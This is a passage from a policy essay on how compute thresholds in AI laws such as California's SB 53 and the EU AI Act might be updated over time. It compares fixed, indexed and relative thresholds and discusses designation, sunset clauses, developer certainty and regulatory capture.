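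The agency worked with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside advisers, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the sociologist Alondra Nelson. The Governor of California's announcement lists mandatory state standards, independent checks at every stage from training to release, wider incident reporting, a power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap the use of AI to build its own successors. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost, led with the shutdown power. None of the listed recommendations changes the 10^26 threshold.

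The agency did address the financial part of the law's scope. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of reactions, the auditing group AVERI agrees with the report that heavy spending on AI research should be enough to make a company a large frontier developer, whatever its revenue. This would close a gap in SB 53, which leaves start-ups with billions from investors but no sales out of that category. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project also praises the report for "fixing scoping in existing state laws".

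The announcement also promises baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, these would cover developers well below 10^26 and make the compute threshold much less important. The legislature will more likely apply the standards to a narrower group. It will then need a definition of that group, which is the question the Department of Technology has to answer.

All of this needs a new statute. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly with the legislature from January, and AVERI wanted a special session before then. If the department meets its deadline, lawmakers will have the department's first review while they write the bill.

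### Thresholds that move by themselves

An indexed threshold changes by a formula, without a vote or an agency decision. In 2000, for example, the US Congress set $50 million as the size at which companies must notify the government of a merger, and tied later changes to the country's gross national product. By 2025 the figure had reached $126.4 million. The formula works because the government already publishes a trusted measure of national output, which no merging company can influence.

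The choice of index matters more than whether the adjustment is automatic. SB 1047 tied its $100 million cost test to consumer prices. At 3 per cent inflation, the test would have risen to about $134 million in ten years. If the price of computing kept halving every 2.1 years, each operation would have become about 27 times cheaper over the same period. Raising the test with inflation would therefore have slightly worsened the drift caused by cheaper computing.

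No government publishes an index of algorithmic efficiency, and researchers' estimates of how fast it improves differ widely. A legislature could avoid this dispute by writing a schedule of reductions into the law. If it had halved the threshold every October from 2024, developers would have known in 2023 that the figure for late 2026 would be 1.25 × 10^25. The schedule would surely be somewhat wrong, but everybody could plan around it.

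A relative definition, such as that of "high-impact capabilities" in Article 3(64) of the AI Act, compares a model with the most advanced ones instead of using a formula. This definition doesn't go out of date, but it is too vague for a developer to apply alone, so the Act adds the presumption at 10^25. The arrangement is sensible because the number only stands in for the definition, which officials can use to decide when the number is wrong. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, with a regular process for updating it.

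A threshold defined relative to the best models works only if regulators know what those models can do. Companies such as Anthropic have stronger models than the ones they sell, so regulators often won't know.

### Three thresholds in December 2026

Suppose lawmakers adopted a threshold of 10^26 in October 2023, the figure Biden's order used that month. After 38 months, a fixed threshold would still be 10^26, while an indexed one that halves every eight months would have fallen to about 3.7 × 10^24.

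A relative threshold, set at one tenth of the largest known training run, depends on which run counts as known. The largest on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list is Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, which would put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25. David Sacks puts the leading models of November 2026 at about 10^27, which would put it at 10^26, the same as the fixed threshold. If the largest run has grown 4.6-fold a year since Grok 3, as in Epoch AI's median projection, it is now about 7.5 × 10^27, and the threshold would be 7.5 × 10^26. The highest of these thresholds is sixteen times the lowest, and the uncertainty arises because companies keep their training totals secret.

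| Model | Estimated training compute | Fixed, 10^26 | Indexed, 3.7 × 10^24 | Tenth of Grok 3, 4.6 × 10^25 | Tenth of projected leader, 7.5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | covered | covered | covered | not covered |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | covered | covered | covered | not covered |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | not covered | covered | covered | not covered |
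| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | not covered | covered | not covered | not covered |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | not covered | covered | not covered | not covered |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | not covered | covered | not covered | not covered |

The fixed threshold covers two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list and misses most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. The indexed threshold covers all 33. It would almost certainly cover the 2026 Claude models too, because a model below it would have used less than a ninth of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compute.

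The indexed threshold also covers many other models. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, adjusted for cheaper chips, renting enough computing power to reach it, at 3.7 × 10^24 operations, now costs a little over $1 million, against about $32 million for 10^26. Many universities and start-ups could pay the smaller sum, and their models might well be weaker than ones already in wide use. GPT-4.5 came out 16 months after Biden's order, when algorithms were about four times as efficient at the same assumed rate, so matching it in October 2023 would have taken about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. Matching a new model at the indexed threshold would have taken only 10^26. The public has therefore had something stronger since February 2025, without the kind of disaster that the order's drafters feared. This is decent evidence that a fully indexed threshold would now be too strict, though it does not prove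 such models harmless.

If the projection is right, the relative threshold errs in the other direction. A model trained with just under 7.5 × 10^26 operations would match one that needed about 2 × 10^28 in 2023. That is 200 times the figure in the order, yet the law would not apply to the model because someone else had trained a larger one.

A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models fairly steady. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that such a threshold would catch 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the total above 10^25 climbs past a hundred. In October 2023, a tenth of the largest known run, GPT-4, was about 2 × 10^24, so with a relative threshold the order would also have covered models that people were using at the time.

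A relative threshold therefore suits a law about the leading developers, and an indexed one suits a law about a particular level of ability, if lawmakers have a reason to think that level is dangerous. Nobody chose 10^26 for such a reason, so indexing it would only have preserved a guess. A threshold that fell on a published timetable, more slowly than efficiency improved, with a second test to exempt small organisations, would probably have worked better than any of the three.

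### Designation and second tests

Officials who can designate models judge each one individually, whatever its training compute. An annex to the AI Act lists what the Commission weighs, including a model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of business and individual users. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider, but no sooner than six months after the decision.

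Designation is the best way to cover a small model that has an unusual dangerous ability, because a general threshold low enough to catch it would also catch hundreds of harmless ones. But officials can designate only the models they know about, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify them. Officials can also be slow. The US government took until April 2025 to restrict Nvidia's H20, a famous product from one of the world's largest companies, and officials would probably notice a small laboratory's model less readily.

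When a law requires a model to pass a compute threshold and its developer to pass a revenue threshold, the revenue test can only reduce the number of developers covered. This addresses the complaint that 10^26 will soon cover hundreds of models, but not the problem of capable models below 10^26. Adding an alternative test, joined by "or", can widen coverage. The research-spending test that AVERI supports would add companies with little revenue, but only those that had already trained a model above the compute threshold. Neither kind of financial test covers the models that the compute figure misses, so lawmakers who add one still have to update the figure.

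### Sunset clauses

Legislators can also set a law to expire, to force a review. This method has a poor record. Parliament renewed the 1903 Act every year without changing the British speed limit. Congress set its main export control law to expire, and the law lapsed in 1994 while officials were rewriting the computer limits. President Clinton kept the regulations in force by declaring a national emergency, and for most of the next 24 years American export controls rested on emergency powers.

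The AI Act puts an expiry date on the Commission's power to amend the threshold, not on the threshold itself. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. If either did, the 10^25 threshold would stay in the Act and only the full legislature could change it, whereas a sunset clause is meant to stop a rule from staying in force by default.

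A statute could let its threshold expire while the rest of the law stays in force. It might provide that a threshold of 10^26 drops to 10^25 on a set date unless the legislature chooses another figure. Companies lobby hardest about thresholds, and the stricter fallback would give them a reason to want the legislature to review the figure on time. If the fallback were looser than the current figure, they would gain by delaying the review.

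### Certainty for developers

Every method that moves a threshold makes it harder for developers to know their duties in advance. Companies plan large training runs months ahead, and their duties under these laws include security and planning that they cannot easily add at the end. A company might start a run of 8 × 10^25 operations in November, under a threshold of 10^26. If an agency lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25 in January, the company becomes a frontier developer halfway through the run.

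Lawmakers can solve most of this by applying the threshold in force when training began. They would then have to decide what counts as the beginning, since SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. A developer could also keep the old threshold by continuing to add to an old model. A time limit of a year or so on the old threshold would deal with that.

Relative thresholds are the hardest to plan around. Whether a training run of 6 × 10^26 operations was covered would depend on what the developer's rivals had trained, which they have no duty to disclose. California requires that developers be able to tell before training whether the law applies to them, which counts strongly against this method. A threshold that changes on a published timetable meets that requirement almost as well as a fixed one.

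### Who controls the update

Legislatures can delegate the power to change a law only within limits. The EU treaty article that created delegated acts lets the Commission amend only "non-essential" elements of an Act. In the US, Congress must give a federal agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, though 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one. Neither rule would be a serious obstacle to letting the Commission or an agency change a compute threshold for a stated purpose.

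Indexing raises the same question, because somebody outside the legislature produces the index. The California Supreme Court considered this in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968). Voters in the city of Alhambra had proposed to pay their firefighters at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid. The court allowed it, partly because Los Angeles was unlikely to overpay its own firefighters for the sake of Alhambra's. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run has some of the same protection, since no company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run just to raise a legal threshold. But a company might exaggerate the size of a run, which costs nothing, so the law would have to use totals that somebody had checked.

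Capture is a bigger danger than unlawful delegation. An agency that revises a technical figure every year hears mostly from the companies the figure affects, because few other people follow the subject. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed exactly the export limits that computer makers had asked for. SB 1047 would have reserved a seat on its board for the AI industry and others for experts on safety, security and weapons. SB 53 limits the danger by letting the department only recommend changes, but companies can then lobby the legislature instead. The department says it may publish every response with the sender's name, which would let people compare its recommendations with what companies asked for.

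The November recommendations have a version of this problem. Charlie Bullock of LawAI welcomed them but noted in the Governor of California's collection that they leave the legislature to decide who selects and pays the independent verifiers. If AI companies do both, the verifiers will have a reason to keep their standards easy to meet.

A body that updates a threshold can move it the wrong way despite good intentions. As more models pass 10^26 operations each year, officials may decide the threshold is too low and raise it, even though better algorithms have made the models just below it more dangerous than those it was written for. Export officials made a similar mistake with fast computers.

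One safeguard is to let an agency tighten a threshold but not loosen it, as Parliament did with the speed limit of 1896. For AI, the agency could lower the compute figure by regulation, but only the legislature could raise it. Companies that wanted a looser rule would then have to argue for it in public. The drawback is that loosening can be slow. After 1896, motorists waited seven years for a higher limit while their cars improved. Such a law would therefore need something like the EU's rebuttal procedure, so that the developer of a harmless model above the threshold could escape the stricter duties without waiting for the legislature.
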